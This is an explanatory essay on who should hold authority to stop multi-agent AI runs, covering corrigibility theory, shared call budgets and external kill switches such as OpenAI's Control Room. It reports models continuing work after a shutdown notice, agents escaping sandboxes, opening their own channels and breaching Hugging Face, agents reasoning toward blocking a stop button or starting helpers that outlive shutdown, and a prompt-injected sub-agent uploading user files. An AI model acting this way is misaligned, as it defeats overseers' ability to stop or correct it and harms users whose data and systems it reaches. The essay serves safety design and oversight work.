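The failure occurs across a fair range of beliefs, even though the differences in the example are only 0.01 and 0.02. Agrawal and colleagues provide a way to check this, which is to apply the same threshold to how much an agent's own action adds when the other agent also acts. For agent 1 this quantity is *f* − *u*₂ = 0.4(*u*₁ − *u*₂), which has a mean of 0.384 and a variance of 0.32. The limit is therefore 0.16, and the mean is well above it. If the two expectations were *m* and −*m* instead of 0.48 and −0.48, both agents launching would be an equilibrium for any *m* above 0.3, while each agent would still defer if alone for *m* up to 0.5. The failure does require the agents to disagree about whose action is the good one,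 or some other departure from plain addition.

The value of work in a call tree is rarely a simple sum of the value of its parts. A comparison of car taxes that leaves out Portugal is worth much less than half of the full note, and two researchers that share a budget affect each other, as the campaigns do.

### From two equals to a hierarchy

A top model moves first and writes the brief, and its sub-agents move later, so they are not equals choosing at once. Agrawal and colleagues leave hierarchies, turn-taking and communication for future work, and say each could make matters better or worse.

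Their own payoffs show how much the order of moves can matter. If agent 1 moves first and agent 2 sees the move, agent 1 does best to ask, because agent 2 will then ask too and agent 1 can expect 0.39. If agent 1 launched instead, agent 2 would also launch, and agent 1 would get −0.10. If agent 2 moves first, it does best to launch, because agent 1 will launch whatever agent 2 does. So the same agents with the same beliefs both defer when agent 1 leads and both launch when agent 2 leads. Someone designing a hierarchy chooses which agent leads, but seldom has a payoff table to guide the choice.

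The common payoff is another simplification. In an earlier version of the paper, Agrawal and colleagues described two countries whose cyber-defence systems have different interests and detect the same threat. If both systems wait for their governments, each side gets 6. If both act, each gets 3. If only one acts, it gets 4 and the other gets 2. Both waiting and both acting are equilibria, so each system's choice depends on what it expects the other to do. Sub-agents that work for one user should have less of this problem, unless their briefs give them conflicting goals.

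The models also assume that every agent can ask the person and that the person knows the true values. *On Corrigibility and Alignment in Multi Agent Games* (2025), an earlier study that found deference in particular cases, also attributes this deference to the agents' beliefs about the human. But a sub-agent often cannot contact the user and can ask only the top model. The *β* in its threshold then measures how reliable the top model is, and the less reliable the sub-agent thinks the top model is, the less reason it has to wait for it. Even when the sub-agent defers to the top model, it defers to a person only if the top model passes the question on.

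### Agents built to accept shutdown

Early work on corrigibility already covered the agents that an AI creates. Soares and colleagues introduced the term in 2015, and *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (Nayebi, 2025) paraphrases their conditions. The agent shuts down when asked and otherwise pursues its goal. It doesn't stop people from pressing the shutdown button or try to get the button pressed. Any sub-agents or successors it builds must also respect shutdown commands. For a top model, this last condition determines whether a stop ends the whole run or only the top model's own loop.

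Thornley's narrower version of the problem is to design an agent that shuts down when someone presses the button, doesn't try to prevent or cause the pressing, and otherwise pursues its goals competently. Thornley says in a footnote that corrigibility, as Soares and colleagues define it, also requires the agent to keep its good behaviour as it creates new sub-agents.

Three theorems show why even the narrower aim is difficult. Under some plausible conditions, an agent that prefers the button unpressed will try to prevent it from being pressed, and one that prefers it pressed will try to get it pressed. An agent discriminating enough to be useful will often have one of these preferences. The more patient an agent is, the more it will give up now to control the button later.

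*Revisiting the shutdown problem* (Thorstad, 2026) gives the example of a dog that picks up something disgusting on a walk. The dog would rather eat it, but drops it when asked. Thorstad explains this by separating what the dog prefers unconditionally from what it prefers given the request. A top model might similarly prefer to continue a run until a person asks it to stop, and prefer to stop from then on. The first view needs the model to have this disposition. But it is hard to know whether training has produced it and whether it will hold in untested situations. In one experiment that Thorstad reviews, a few models kept working after a shutdown notice.

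#### Preferences only between runs of the same length

In *Shutdownable Agents through POST-Agency* (2025), Thornley proposes to solve the problem by removing the preference that causes it. The agent would have preferences only between trajectories in which shutdown happens at the same time.

Imagine a run that lasts either 5 rounds or 12, depending on whether someone presses the button. If the agent leaves the button alone, the two lengths are equally likely, and it completes 4 pieces of work in the short run or 11 in the long one. It could instead spend a round blocking the button. The long run would then be 90% likely, but the agent would complete only 3 pieces or 10. An agent that maximises its expected output blocks the button, because 0.1 × 3 + 0.9 × 10 = 9.3 is more than 0.5 × 4 + 0.5 × 11 = 7.5. An agent that compares only runs of equal length has 4 against 3 and 11 against 10, and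 on both comparisons it does better to leave the button alone. (The general result needs further conditions on how the agent chooses under uncertainty.)

The agent needs a gap in its preferences between the two lengths, one that small improvements to either don't close. Indifference would not be enough because, as Thornley notes, it turns into a preference as soon as one option improves at all. An indifferent agent would therefore resist a stop to get one more correct figure into the note.

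An agent like this would let a person stop it, but it has no reason to suggest a shutdown when the run is going badly. It can still finish a task and say so. But Thornley requires that the agent not cause the button to be pressed, which rules out part of what made the top model attractive, its ability to recognise harm and call for a halt. Thorstad drops this requirement because encouraging a shutdown may be desirable when the agent's actions would lead to catastrophe. Thorstad also argues that the technical solutions proposed so far have a high "safety tax", meaning they make the model perform worse.

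The proposal seems to cover sub-agents only in part. The top model has no reason to start a helper to guard the button, because doing so takes effort and gains nothing at any given length. But if the top model's goal includes results that arrive after its own shutdown, a helper that simply keeps working after that shutdown improves the outcome at every length, so the top model has a reason to start one. Such a helper could be as ordinary as a researcher running in the background, and it may be a different model with preferences of its own.

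#### Ranked objectives

Nayebi instead gives the agent five objectives in order of priority: deferring to the person, keeping the off switch usable, telling the truth, avoiding irreversible effects and doing the task. Their weights are far enough apart that success at the task can't make up for a failure to defer.

If the task is worth at most 10 points either way, weights of 43, 30, 22, 21 and 1 meet the conditions in the simplest case. Acting without asking moves the deference score from +1 to −1, which loses the agent 86 points. The agent could gain at most 44 points for truthfulness, 21 for caution and 20 for the task, a total of 85. It can't gain any for keeping the switch usable, because asking already earns full marks there. The agent therefore asks, since acting without asking would lower its total score by at least one point.

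The agent would lose the same 86 points by switching itself off. In this one-step version, it always hands the decision to a person and never ends the work on its own judgement. That makes it good at passing on a person's order to stop, but no help to a user who is away. Nayebi also proves that deference doesn't guarantee good results. Good results also require a vigilant person who switches the agent off whenever its work looks likely to do more harm than good.

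Nayebi's many-round version explicitly covers sub-agents. The agent can start another agent from given code, weights or a prompt, and the definition of corrigibility requires every agent started this way to meet the same safety conditions in all later rounds. The proof assumes that each new agent inherits the five objectives unchanged. Today's runtimes offer nothing comparable. In Claude Code, a top model can use its brief to tell a sub-agent to defer, but not to install an objective.

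The theorem for many rounds also requires the safety margins to exceed a quantity that rises with the importance the agent gives to later rounds. With the weights as Nayebi defines them, this is possible only if the agent values a reward in the next round at less than a ninth of the same reward now. An agent that discounts the future so steeply would plan poorly. The theorem does allow for small errors in objectives the agent has learned from data, but with this discounting its bound multiplies them by more than 35 billion over twelve rounds. It therefore gives little assurance about an agent whose objectives are only approximately right.

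If someone tampers with an agent so that it no longer has the five objectives, no general method can determine whether it will ever break the rules. Nayebi proves this by showing that such a method would also solve the halting problem. Checking an agent over a fixed number of rounds is feasible, which helps with short runs.

An operator can get something close to inheritance by using the same model for the top agent and every sub-agent, because they then share whatever disposition training gave the model. But they also share the model's weaknesses, as stacked supervisors do.

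## The second view: ordinary code that counts should hold the authority

The second view gives ordinary code, rather than a model, the authority to stop the run. Before the run starts, a person sets a limit, such as 500 model calls or $25, and the runtime counts down from it. At zero, the runtime makes no more calls. Because ordinary code enforces the limit, nothing a model outputs during the run can raise it.

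The counter doesn't have to detect that a run has gone wrong. That is a large advantage, because no program can even reliably tell whether a run will end.

### What a step limit guarantees

A more complex runtime would examine a run and predict whether it will finish by itself, but no method can do this for every program. This result, known as the undecidability of the halting problem, goes back to Alan Turing's work of 1936.

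Suppose someone has written a tester that takes any program and any input and always correctly reports whether the program would finish on that input. Someone else can then write a second program that takes the text of any program and uses the tester to find out whether that program would finish if given its own text as input. The second program loops forever if the tester reports that it would finish, and otherwise finishes at once. When the second program is given its own text, it does the opposite of what the tester reports about it. The tester is therefore wrong in this case, so no tester can be correct for every program and input.

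The theorem only rules out a method that works for every program. Many programs are easy to judge, such as a loop that visits eight web pages. But an agent that can write and run code can start any program at all, so no tester can cover everything it might do. (A real computer has finite memory, which makes the question answerable in principle, but there are far too many possible states to check.)

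A step limit removes the need to predict whether a program will finish. If a second program runs the first program one step at a time and quits after a million steps, the first ends within a million steps, provided that each step ends. But if the limit cuts the first program off, nobody learns whether it was about to finish.

### The proof for a call tree

The same argument works for a whole tree of models if three rules hold. The run has one budget of *B* units. The runtime deducts at least one unit before every model call, whichever agent requested it, and blocks the call if the balance is too low. Nothing adds units to the budget.

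After *n* calls, at least *n* units are gone, so at most *B* − *n* remain. The balance never falls below zero, so *n* cannot exceed *B*. The proof does not depend on the shape of the tree, the order of the calls or the quality of the models. It would hold even if every model in the tree were trying to keep the run going.

A dollar budget is sure to stop the calls only if each one costs at least some minimum amount. If the first call cost $1, the second 50 cents, the third 25 cents and so on, the calls could continue forever without the total ever exceeding $2. Real prices don't shrink like this, but a call to a model on the user's own computer may cost nothing, and a dollar budget doesn't limit free calls. The runtime can therefore cap the number of calls as well as the dollars spent.

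A budget can also easily grow by accident. *Concordat* (2026) describes software that gives each sub-agent an allowance and subtracts the same amount from the parent's allowance. Version 0.0.3 accepted negative amounts, so a parent with 100 units that gave a child −50 ended up with 150. Version 0.0.4 fixed this.

*Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning* (2026) proposes a budget for temporary extra permissions. Sub-agents share the budget with their parent, and it refills at a steady rate up to a ceiling. A refilling budget limits how much an agent can use per hour, but a run that drew on one for its calls could go on forever. The bound on a run also moves whenever someone raises its budget partway through.

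The proof limits the number of calls, but not how long each one takes. A single command that waits for keyboard input can keep a run from ending with 499 of its 500 units left. Each model call and each tool call therefore needs its own time or token limit. If each model call and the tools it requests finish within two minutes, a run with a budget of 500 ends within 1,000 minutes (almost 17 hours), plus the time the runtime takes for its own work. Few users would want to wait that long, so a deadline for the whole run is useful too.

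The runtime can set the token limit from the remaining budget. *MeterRouter* (2026) does this in a system that chooses models for a group of agents. It calculates the lowest possible price of a call by adding the price of the input to the price of a minimum-length answer. If the starting budget can't cover that price for any model, it blocks the job without making a call. Otherwise, it sets the maximum output length from the remaining budget.

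Suppose a model costs $3 per million input tokens and $15 per million output tokens, and 12 cents remain in the budget. Sending 20,000 tokens costs 6 cents. The other 6 cents buy 4,000 tokens of output, so the runtime sets that as the output limit.

### Why separate caps are weak

A cap on each agent is easier to build than a shared budget, because no agent's count depends on any other's. But the caps multiply with each level of sub-agents. If each agent may take 20 turns and start one sub-agent on each turn, then three levels below the top model, the default depth in Claude Code, allow up to 8,000 agents at the lowest level alone.

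| Level | Agents | Turns allowed |
|---|---|---|
| Top model | 1 | 20 |
| First level below | 20 | 400 |
| Second level below | 400 | 8,000 |
| Third level below | 8,000 | 160,000 |
| Total | 8,421 | 168,420 |

At 5 cents a turn, 168,420 turns cost $8,421, even though no agent has broken its own limit. A budget of 500 turns shared by all the agents would cap the total at $25.

The separate caps guarantee that the run ends, but too late to be useful. The total also depends heavily on the settings. Adding a fourth level raises it to 3,368,420 turns, while halving the turn cap to 10 in the original case lowers it to 11,110. If a model can start five sub-agents per turn instead of one, three levels allow 20,202,020 turns. Few runs would come near these figures, but a limit is meant for runs that go wrong, for example because every agent is told to delegate its work.

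A depth limit alone doesn't bound the number of calls, because it doesn't restrict how many sub-agents can start at one level. The same is true of ordinary software. Bubble, a service for building web applications without writing code, stops chains of workflows at a depth of 10 by default. Bubble's *Infinite recursion protection* gives the example of one workflow that schedules 1,000 others. All 1,000 run, because each has a depth of 1.

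A cap on how many sub-agents are active at once doesn't limit the total number created, because a parent can start another whenever one finishes. The cap can also allow many at once. OpenClaw lets each agent have five active children by default, so five levels permit 5 + 25 + 125 + 625 + 3,125 = 3,905 sub-agents at the same time. OpenClaw can also limit how many of an agent's children execute at once, but according to its documentation, each nested orchestrator gets its own allowance instead of sharing the root's.

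A runtime can keep one budget for the whole tree of agents, or divide the budget as the top model delegates work. In the electric-car run, the top model might give each of its two researchers 150 of 500 units and keep 200. If the Portugal researcher gets stuck, it can't use up the Norway researcher's share, but it may run out while the Norway researcher has units to spare. *Agent libOS* (2026) describes a runtime that charges each use to the agent responsible and to every agent above it. This makes it possible to cap each branch and the whole tree at the same time, even if the branch caps add up to more than the total.

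### Paying before the call

Agents working in parallel can still overspend a shared budget. Suppose 50 sub-agents are each about to make a call that costs up to $0.40, and the budget has $0.40 left. If the runtime checks the balance before each call but deducts the price afterwards, all 50 calls can pass the check before it deducts anything. Together they can cost $20, so the run can overspend by $19.60.

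To prevent this, the runtime can reserve the full $0.40 before the call, checking the balance and deducting from it in one step that no other call can interrupt. The first call then takes the balance to zero, and the runtime refuses the other 49. If the first call costs only $0.25, the runtime returns $0.15. These refunds don't break the termination proof as long as the runtime keeps at least one unit from each call.

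In *Token Budgets*, Khan (2026) tested this with three sub-agents running at the same time. They shared a budget of 60 units, each worth a thousandth of a cent, and each call cost 23 units. When the code checked the budget before each call and deducted the cost afterward, all three calls went ahead and spent a total of 69 units in all 30 trials. When it used a lock and reserved 31 units for each call, only one call went ahead and spending stayed within the budget in all 30 trials. The trials were nearly identical, so they show how the error arises but not how often it happens in practice.

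The cautious version also refused a call that the budget could have covered. Two calls would have used 46 units, but their reservations came to 62, which exceeded the budget of 60. In a third version, Khan split the budget into three shares of 20, and the runtime refused every call because no share covered a reservation. When Khan raised the budget to 100, all three calls went ahead and used 69 units.

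Reserving too much can therefore block tasks that the budget could cover. Khan's default method reserves four to six times what a call costs. In a test with 40 tasks and a 5-cent cap, it completed 22 tasks for a total of 4.04 cents and refused the other 18. At that average cost, about five more would have fit under the cap.

The 63 confirmed cases of overspending that Khan collected from 21 agent projects between 2023 and 2026 make clear the practical need for such limits. In the most expensive case, one user lost about $2,150. Khan chose projects partly because they had reports of overspending, so the collection doesn't show how common it is.

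Khan also ran a retry loop under a 2-cent cap with five existing controls, 30 times each. All five overspent every time. Three of them, from LangGraph, CrewAI and AutoGen, counted turns or steps rather than money. That makes the test hardly fair to them, but Khan included them because operators use them as spending limits. The other two tracked money but checked it only after each response. Khan's own library, which reserves the cost first, never overspent. Neither did a four-line Python counter that used the same estimates for a single agent, so the reservation seems to matter more than the programming language.

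*Agent Contracts* (2026) gives another example of a late check. It requires sub-agents' budgets to add up to no more than their parent's, and this held in all 50 trials with three agents. But one agent with a limit of 40,000 tokens had used 56,000 by the time the runtime halted it.

Khan warns that even a reservation may be too small for reasoning models, which produce hidden text before they answer. Providers bill for the hidden tokens, and the ordinary output limit doesn't always cover them. When it doesn't, the bound on dollars fails, but the bound on the number of calls still holds.

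Lost messages cause a further problem. *Fault-Tolerant Budget Conservation in Distributed Multi-Agent Delegation* (Zhu and Wang, 2026) describes a coordinator that is allowed two payments and gives one to each of two workers. Worker B makes its payment. Worker A sends a payment request, but the reply never arrives. The controller assumes that A has failed and refunds its allotment, which B then spends. A's original payment then goes through, so the workers have made three payments on a budget of two.

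In Zhu and Wang's design, a timeout alone never justifies a refund. The unit stays charged until there is trustworthy proof that the payment didn't happen, and if no proof arrives, the system can write the unit off. This wastes some budget and may force a worker to stop early. Zhu and Wang checked the design with formal models and simulated crashes, but not in production.

### Gas on Ethereum

Ethereum, a public blockchain, has used this kind of limit since 2015 for programs written by strangers. Every computer that checks the chain has to be able to run these programs, called contracts, so without a limit, a contract with an endless loop would stall all of those computers. Because no test can detect every such contract, Ethereum charges for computation instead.

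Each instruction requires a certain number of units called gas. The sender of a transaction sets a gas limit and must have enough money to cover it before execution starts. The system deducts gas as the contract runs and stops the contract when the next instruction requires more gas than remains.

Contracts can call other contracts, much as agents start sub-agents, and pass them gas. Suppose a contract has 80,000 gas left and gives 50,000 to a second contract. The second can call a third and a fourth, but the second, third and fourth together can't use more than 50,000. If they use 30,000, the other 20,000 goes back to the first contract, which then has 50,000. Ethereum also limits nested calls to a depth of 1,024, but gas limits the total amount of work.

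Since 2016, a contract has been able to pass on at most 63/64 of its remaining gas to a contract it calls. The rest lets it do a little work if that contract uses up everything it received. A call tree needs a similar reserve. If the two researchers spend the entire shared budget, the top model can't write the note, and the user gets no result from 500 paid calls. A runtime can prevent this by holding back enough for one last call.

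Ethereum is an imperfect precedent for two reasons. Its rules fix the price of each operation, while the price of a model call depends on how much the model writes, so an agent's runtime has to reserve enough for the longest possible output. And when a contract runs out of gas, Ethereum keeps the fee but undoes the changes made during that call, whereas a runtime that stops an agent halfway through a job can't undo emails the agent has already sent.

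### The limits in current software

Most agent software has some limit of this kind. The figures below come from documentation as of October 2026, except those for Semantic Kernel and the Vercel AI SDK, which Wang, Wang and Wu recorded in August and early September.

| Software | What the limit counts | Value |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI Agents SDK | Turns in one run | The developer can set it |
| LangGraph | Steps in one run | A default that the developer can raise |
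| Semantic Kernel | Rounds | 5 by default |
| Vercel AI SDK | Steps | 20 by default |
| Claude Code | Levels of sub-agents | 3 by default |
| OpenClaw | Levels of sub-agents | 5 |
| OpenClaw | Active children of one agent | 5 by default |

These limits are hard stops for whatever they count. According to OpenAI's *Running agents*, the runtime raises an error when a run exceeds its maximum number of turns. It also describes handoffs, in which one agent passes the job to another within the same loop, so both agents' turns count toward the same limit. LangChain's *GraphRecursionError* describes a similar error for LangGraph, LangChain's framework for workflows, and shows developers how to raise the limit, using 1,000 as an example. OpenClaw enforces its depth limit by not giving agents at the lowest level the tools to start sub-agents.

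None of the limits in the table applies to the total across all calls in a tree. Claude Code's optional spending limit comes closer, but the runtime checks it only after a response arrives.

Documentation can also lag behind the software. Starting in version 2.1.172, sub-agents in Claude Code could start their own sub-agents. *Nested subagents*, a page on the independent site claudefa.st, noted at the time that Anthropic's documentation still said they couldn't. A developer who relied on the documentation would have planned for one level of sub-agents when the software allowed more.

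### A limit has to cover the loop

A program can contain a limit and still run forever if the limit applies to the wrong loop. Suppose a developer caps the electric-car agent at 20 turns, then writes an outer loop that restarts it until a checker approves the note. Each attempt ends within 20 turns, but the number of attempts has no limit, so the program will keep restarting the agent if the checker never approves.

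Hou and colleagues looked for such gaps in their July 2026 study of infinite agentic loops, the source of the Bisheng example. Because of the halting problem, no static analysis of source code can decide for every program whether its loops end. Their analysis instead checks whether a loop that makes costly calls or keeps adding to the agent's history has a firm limit, which is easier to determine.

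The tool first translates each project into a common description of its loops, model calls, tools, stored text and limits. This includes loops that a framework creates implicitly, for example when a developer connects two workflow steps in a circle. The tool then builds a graph of which action can lead to which and finds the groups of actions that can lead back to themselves. For each group, it identifies what decides whether the loop continues and checks whether a limit covers the whole path.

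This process produced 340 candidates from the 6,549 repositories. A language model then filtered out those that looked harmless, and two of the researchers reviewed the remaining 74 by hand. Six of these did have a working limit, but in a place the tool had failed to recognise.

Of the 68 confirmed failures, 17 were retries without a limit, the most common type. In the LiteRAG project, a planner requests a plan from a model and tries again whenever the program can't parse the answer or rejects the plan. The loop continues as long as the model keeps producing malformed plans. Another 16 failures were loops of tool calls, and 14 were conversations between agents with no cap on turns. When the model returns an empty answer, one of NVIDIA's published example assistants adds a message requesting a real one and calls the model again, with no limit on the number of repeats.

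The count of 68 is probably too low. Hou and colleagues also gave 264 of the projects to a coding agent and to a model that read the files one by one. Together, the agent and the model found seven real failures that the tool had missed, although each found far fewer of the 68 than the tool did. The tool's filtering also varied between runs, and in two repeat runs on the same 264 projects it reported 64 and 60 of the 68 confirmed failures.

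Hou and colleagues recommend that frameworks apply a default budget wherever a loop can start and carry it along the whole path, instead of offering limits as optional settings on each part. A shared budget for the whole tree does this automatically, because the outer loop in the electric-car example would spend from the same 500 units as the agent it restarts. The budget has to belong to the job, because if each restart created a new one, total spending could exceed 500 units.

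### The objection that a counter is blind to quality

A budget of 500 calls won't end the run when the note is finished after 12, and it will cut off a difficult comparison that needs 510 just before the end. A counter also can't detect harm, such as an agent deleting a user's files on its second call.

Experience can help set the limit. If similar jobs usually take 12 calls, a limit of 60 leaves room for hard cases and still ends a runaway job early. But jobs differ, and *Semantic Early-Stopping for Iterative LLM Agent Loops* tests whether a rule that uses the content can do better than a fixed number.

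In its experiment, one model writes an answer to a question, another criticises it, and the first revises it, for up to six rounds. After each revision, a small program converts the draft into a list of 384 numbers, chosen so that texts with similar meanings have similar lists. The distance between two lists, measured by the angle between them, shows how much the meaning has changed. The loop stops when this distance stays below 0.06 for two rounds in a row.

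One question was whether cypress and ajuga are both genera. The distance was 0.144 after the first revision, 0.027 after the second and 0.007 after the third, so the loop stopped at round four. By then the answer had grown from 16 words to 162.

A fuller version of the rule also stops if the critic approves the draft or if a judge model's score for the draft fails to rise. To compare the rules fairly, the study generated all six rounds once for each question and then worked out where each rule would have stopped. The table gives results for 60 test questions. Quality is the judge's score, from 0 to 1, and it averaged 0.670 after six rounds.

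| Stopping rule | Average rounds | Tokens compared with six rounds | Change in quality |
|---|---|---|---|
| After the first draft | 1 | −86% | +0.030 |
| After three rounds | 3 | −53% | +0.001 |
| When the drafts stop changing | 3.92 | −38% | −0.004 |
| When the critic approves | 6 | 0% | 0 |
| Full rule, with the judge | 2.40 | +129% | −0.004 |
| Best round, chosen in hindsight | 2.73 | +170% | +0.115 |

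Checking whether the drafts had stopped changing saved 38% of the tokens with no detectable loss of quality. The full rule stopped sooner but used more than twice as many tokens as running all six rounds, because it called the judge on every round. Waiting for the critic's approval saved no tokens.

These results give the objection little support, because a simple cap of three rounds saved more than the rule that compared drafts, with no detectable loss either. Stopping after the first draft saved the most. The main problem with the six-round counter was that its limit was too high. However, the questions had short answers, and the same small model wrote, criticised and judged them. A long research job might benefit more from revision, and it would be harder to find one limit that suits a varied set of jobs.

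The last row shows that one of the six rounds often seemed to produce a much better draft, but none of the practical rules could select it. Part of this apparent improvement is probably due to chance, since the highest of several noisy scores will look good even if all the drafts are equally good.

The unconditional fail-safe at the end of the full rule supports the second view more than the savings do. The content signals can only end the loop early. The round number rises by one each time, so the fail-safe ends the loop within six rounds whatever the drafts contain, even if an adversary wrote them.

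An earlier version of the project made the stronger claim that successive drafts must converge on a single answer. The paper withdraws that claim because nobody has shown that a language model's revisions behave this way. In the test, the drafts tended to change less in later rounds, but the change shrank at every step in only about 5% of cases.

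## The third view: a switch outside the agent should hold the authority

A budget ends a run eventually, but some runs have to stop at once. Suppose the Portugal researcher opens a page with instructions to send the user's files to a stranger, and it starts uploading them. The run has used 6 of its 500 calls, so the budget could let it continue for hours.

The third view gives the authority to a switch outside the agent that a person or a monitor can use at any moment. A monitor is a program or model that watches a run and can raise an alarm or order a stop. *Can We Stop Malicious AI?* (Lee, Kim and Park, 2025) traces this kind of kill switch to industrial machinery. An emergency-stop button halts a machine from outside, so it works whatever the machine is doing.

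An agent can often run commands, so it may be able to tamper with a switch on its own machine. CIOL's *OpenAI Builds 35-Second Kill Switch for Risky AI Research* reports that agents in OpenAI's cybersecurity tests in July 2026 exploited weaknesses in shared research infrastructure, set up their own communication channels and got into systems at the company Hugging Face. A stop button that depended on the same infrastructure could have been vulnerable to the same attack.

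A switch covers only the enforcing half of stop authority, because someone or something still has to decide to use it.

### Where a switch can act

An agent needs a running program, credentials, a network connection, model output and hardware. An operator can take away any one of these, but each choice leaves something running.

| Point | What the operator does | What stops | What can continue |
|---|---|---|---|
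| Process | Kills the runtime | That runtime's model calls and tool requests | Programs the agent started separately, jobs on other machines |
| Credentials | Revokes keys and passwords | New access to the accounts they open | Work on files the agent already has |
| Network | Blocks traffic | Contact with anything outside the block | Everything inside the block |
| Model output | Refuses the job's requests to the model | Every further decision by the model | The runtime and commands already under way |
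| Hardware | Cuts the power | Everything on those machines | Copies and jobs elsewhere |

In the upload example, killing the runtime prevents further model calls, but the upload may be a separate program that the operating system leaves running. Revoking the user's cloud-storage password protects only the files the researcher hasn't downloaded yet. Refusing model output keeps the researcher from choosing more files, but a command already copying a whole folder will finish. Cutting the power ends the upload along with everyone else's jobs on the machine, and may destroy evidence of what happened.

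Blocking the network is the best response here because it cuts off the upload. If the researcher were deleting local files, a network block would be useless, and the operator would need to kill the runtime and everything it had started. An operator who doesn't yet know what the agent is doing may need several switches at once.

Some companies already offer switches that withhold access. Axios' *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes* (2026) describes Agent Kill Switch, a product from Salesforce's MuleSoft that targets the resources agents need. OpenAI warns in its developer documentation that it may temporarily revoke access to some models if it detects suspicious cybersecurity activity in a customer's traffic. If the customer labels each request with an identifier for the end user, OpenAI can tell whose requests to block and cut off only that user. Otherwise, the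 whole organisation may lose access.

A network block works only if it has no gaps. NDTV's *OpenAI Builds A 'Kill Switch' To Stop Risky AI Model Work* reports that in September 2026, an OpenAI research model reached an external chatbot through a gap in the internet restrictions on its sandbox, the closed-off environment where it was training. In *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), OpenAI had already described network controls meant to ensure that no single breach would be enough to give an agent internet access.

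Hardware switches are mostly still a proposal. TechRadar's *'The models are really devious'* reports that Richard Ho, OpenAI's head of hardware, has called for kill switches built into the hardware of future AI systems. Ho is concerned that software safeguards rely on the hardware working as intended. A hardware switch would still work if an agent had taken over the operating system, but it would not stop a copy of the agent in another data centre.

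### OpenAI's Control Room

OpenAI placed its own switch at the point of model output. *Control Room*, a post of 9 November 2026, describes a central system that tracks and can stop the jobs using models across the company's research infrastructure. These jobs include training, evaluation and data processing.

ETV Bharat's *OpenAI Develops AI Kill Switch For Rogue Models* (2026) sets out the company's example, which runs as follows.

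1. A researcher starts a job. The job's program registers with Control Room, requests an identifier and links the job to an approved safety case, a documented argument that the work is safe enough to do.
2. Control Room records the job and returns the identifier.
3. The program requests output from an inference engine, the system that runs a model on specialised chips. The request includes the identifier.
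4. Before producing anything, the engine checks with Control Room that the job may still run. If it may, the engine produces the output and sends it back.
5. A person or a monitoring system orders a stop, and Control Room marks the identifier as stopped.
6. The job's program is still running and requests more output. The engine checks again, Control Room denies permission, and the engine refuses the request.

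The check in the fourth and sixth steps is an inference authorisation. It makes Control Room a hard stop for model output, because nothing the model has written affects the engine's refusal. The job's program doesn't have to cooperate either, since it gets no more model output however often it repeats its request.

According to CIOL, a stop applies to all models and engines working under the same identifier. If every call in a call tree carried one identifier, a stop would cut off the top model and its sub-agents together, and the top model wouldn't have to pass the order down. But commands they had already started could continue, because Control Room withholds only model output.

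OpenAI chose not to put the check in the researchers' own programs because many teams write those programs and change them often, which makes them a poor place for a critical safeguard (Raj, 2026, *Stopped in 35 secs*). Inference engines have fewer and more uniform code paths. Even a new experiment with a badly written loop has to go through the same engine to get any output.

The check works only if the engine running the model performs it. The Insider's *OpenAI внедрила систему Control Room, которая за 35 секунд останавливает ИИ-модель*, a Russian-language report, says that OpenAI continually looks for models running outside the system. Control Room also doesn't cover the models OpenAI serves to the public. Raj explains that this service is more centralised and already has its own tools for taking models down.

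### Why a stop can take 35 seconds

OpenAI says the job can keep making progress for at most 35 seconds after Control Room receives an order. The delay comes from caching, which is storing an answer briefly to avoid requesting it again. According to The Indian Express' *OpenAI's new kill switch can stop 'rogue' AI models in 35 seconds*, the company needs the cache to handle the volume of authorisation requests.

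As an invented example, suppose an engine receives 1,000 requests a second from one job, and each permission lasts 30 seconds. The engine then checks with Control Room once every 30 seconds instead of 30,000 times. But if it gets permission at noon and someone stops the job one second later, the engine can keep producing output for another 29 seconds.

OpenAI says it is working to reduce the delay to zero. One way would be to check every request afresh, which would create far more traffic. Control Room could also send each stop order straight to the engines, but a message can get lost, so the stored permissions would still need to expire as a backup.

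The 35-second figure comes from OpenAI itself. CIOL notes that the company has not published independent tests of how the system performs under different conditions. It also has not disclosed how often it has used Control Room to end jobs, or how many of those stops followed false alarms.

### The whole time to stop

The 35 seconds begin when the order arrives. From the user's point of view, the clock starts when the agent first does something dangerous:

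time to stop = detection + decision + enforcement.

Under OpenAI's August 2026 rules, when a monitor identifies a likely breach of a critical security boundary, the system pages the safety, security and research teams. If they can't conclusively establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false, OpenAI says they "are expected to pause the activity". The rule is older than Control Room, and later reports describe monitors that can order a stop themselves, but the rule and Control Room together show what a fast switch adds to a human decision.

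If the teams use their full 30 minutes and the switch takes its full 35 seconds, the job continues for 1,835 seconds after the alert, and the switch accounts for about 2% of that time. If 100 agents each act once every 10 seconds, an assumed rate, they take 18,350 actions before the job stops.

This total leaves out the time taken for detection. OpenAI aims to issue an alert within 30 minutes after its monitoring system surfaces concerning activity. There may also be a delay before the system checks that activity. NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Reveals How It Plans To Stop AI Agents* reports that, in training runs of its most advanced models, OpenAI checks at the end of each of the agent's turns and whenever the agent summarises its earlier work, and is moving towards checking at least every 30 minutes. The table adds these delays one at a time, assuming each runs to its limit.

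| Periods included | Total time | Actions | Share due to enforcement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Enforcement | 35 s | 350 | 100% |
| Plus 30 minutes to decide | 30 min 35 s | 18,350 | 1.9% |
| Plus 30 minutes to issue the alert | 60 min 35 s | 36,350 | 1.0% |
| Plus a 30-minute gap between checks | 90 min 35 s | 54,350 | 0.6% |

Making the switch instant would save 350 actions. Giving the teams 10 minutes instead of 30 would save 12,000.

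Before Control Room existed, enforcement took up much more of the time. In the September incident, the monitoring system flagged the breach within 15 minutes and a person began reviewing the alert three minutes later, according to Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training*. But NDTV reports that staff shut the run down by hand only about two and a half hours after that. OpenAI said the run had not stopped automatically as expected, "leading to confusion around whether it should have been stopped", so the failed enforcement delayed the decision too. With Control Room, an order to stop would take effect within 35 seconds, but people can still acknowledge an alert without deciding whether to give the order.

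Whether an hour is too long depends on how quickly the harm comes. When OpenAI replayed the recorded activity from the Hugging Face attack through its expanded monitors, the monitors raised an alert about 30 minutes after the agents had escaped their sandbox. According to Business Today, that was more than 30 hours before the agents breached Hugging Face's systems. Even with another 30 minutes for the decision and 35 seconds for the switch, OpenAI would have had more than 29 hours left before the breach. The company already knew about the attack when it ran this test, so the result may make the monitors look better than they are. In the upload example, by contrast, the stranger would have all the files long before the hour was up.

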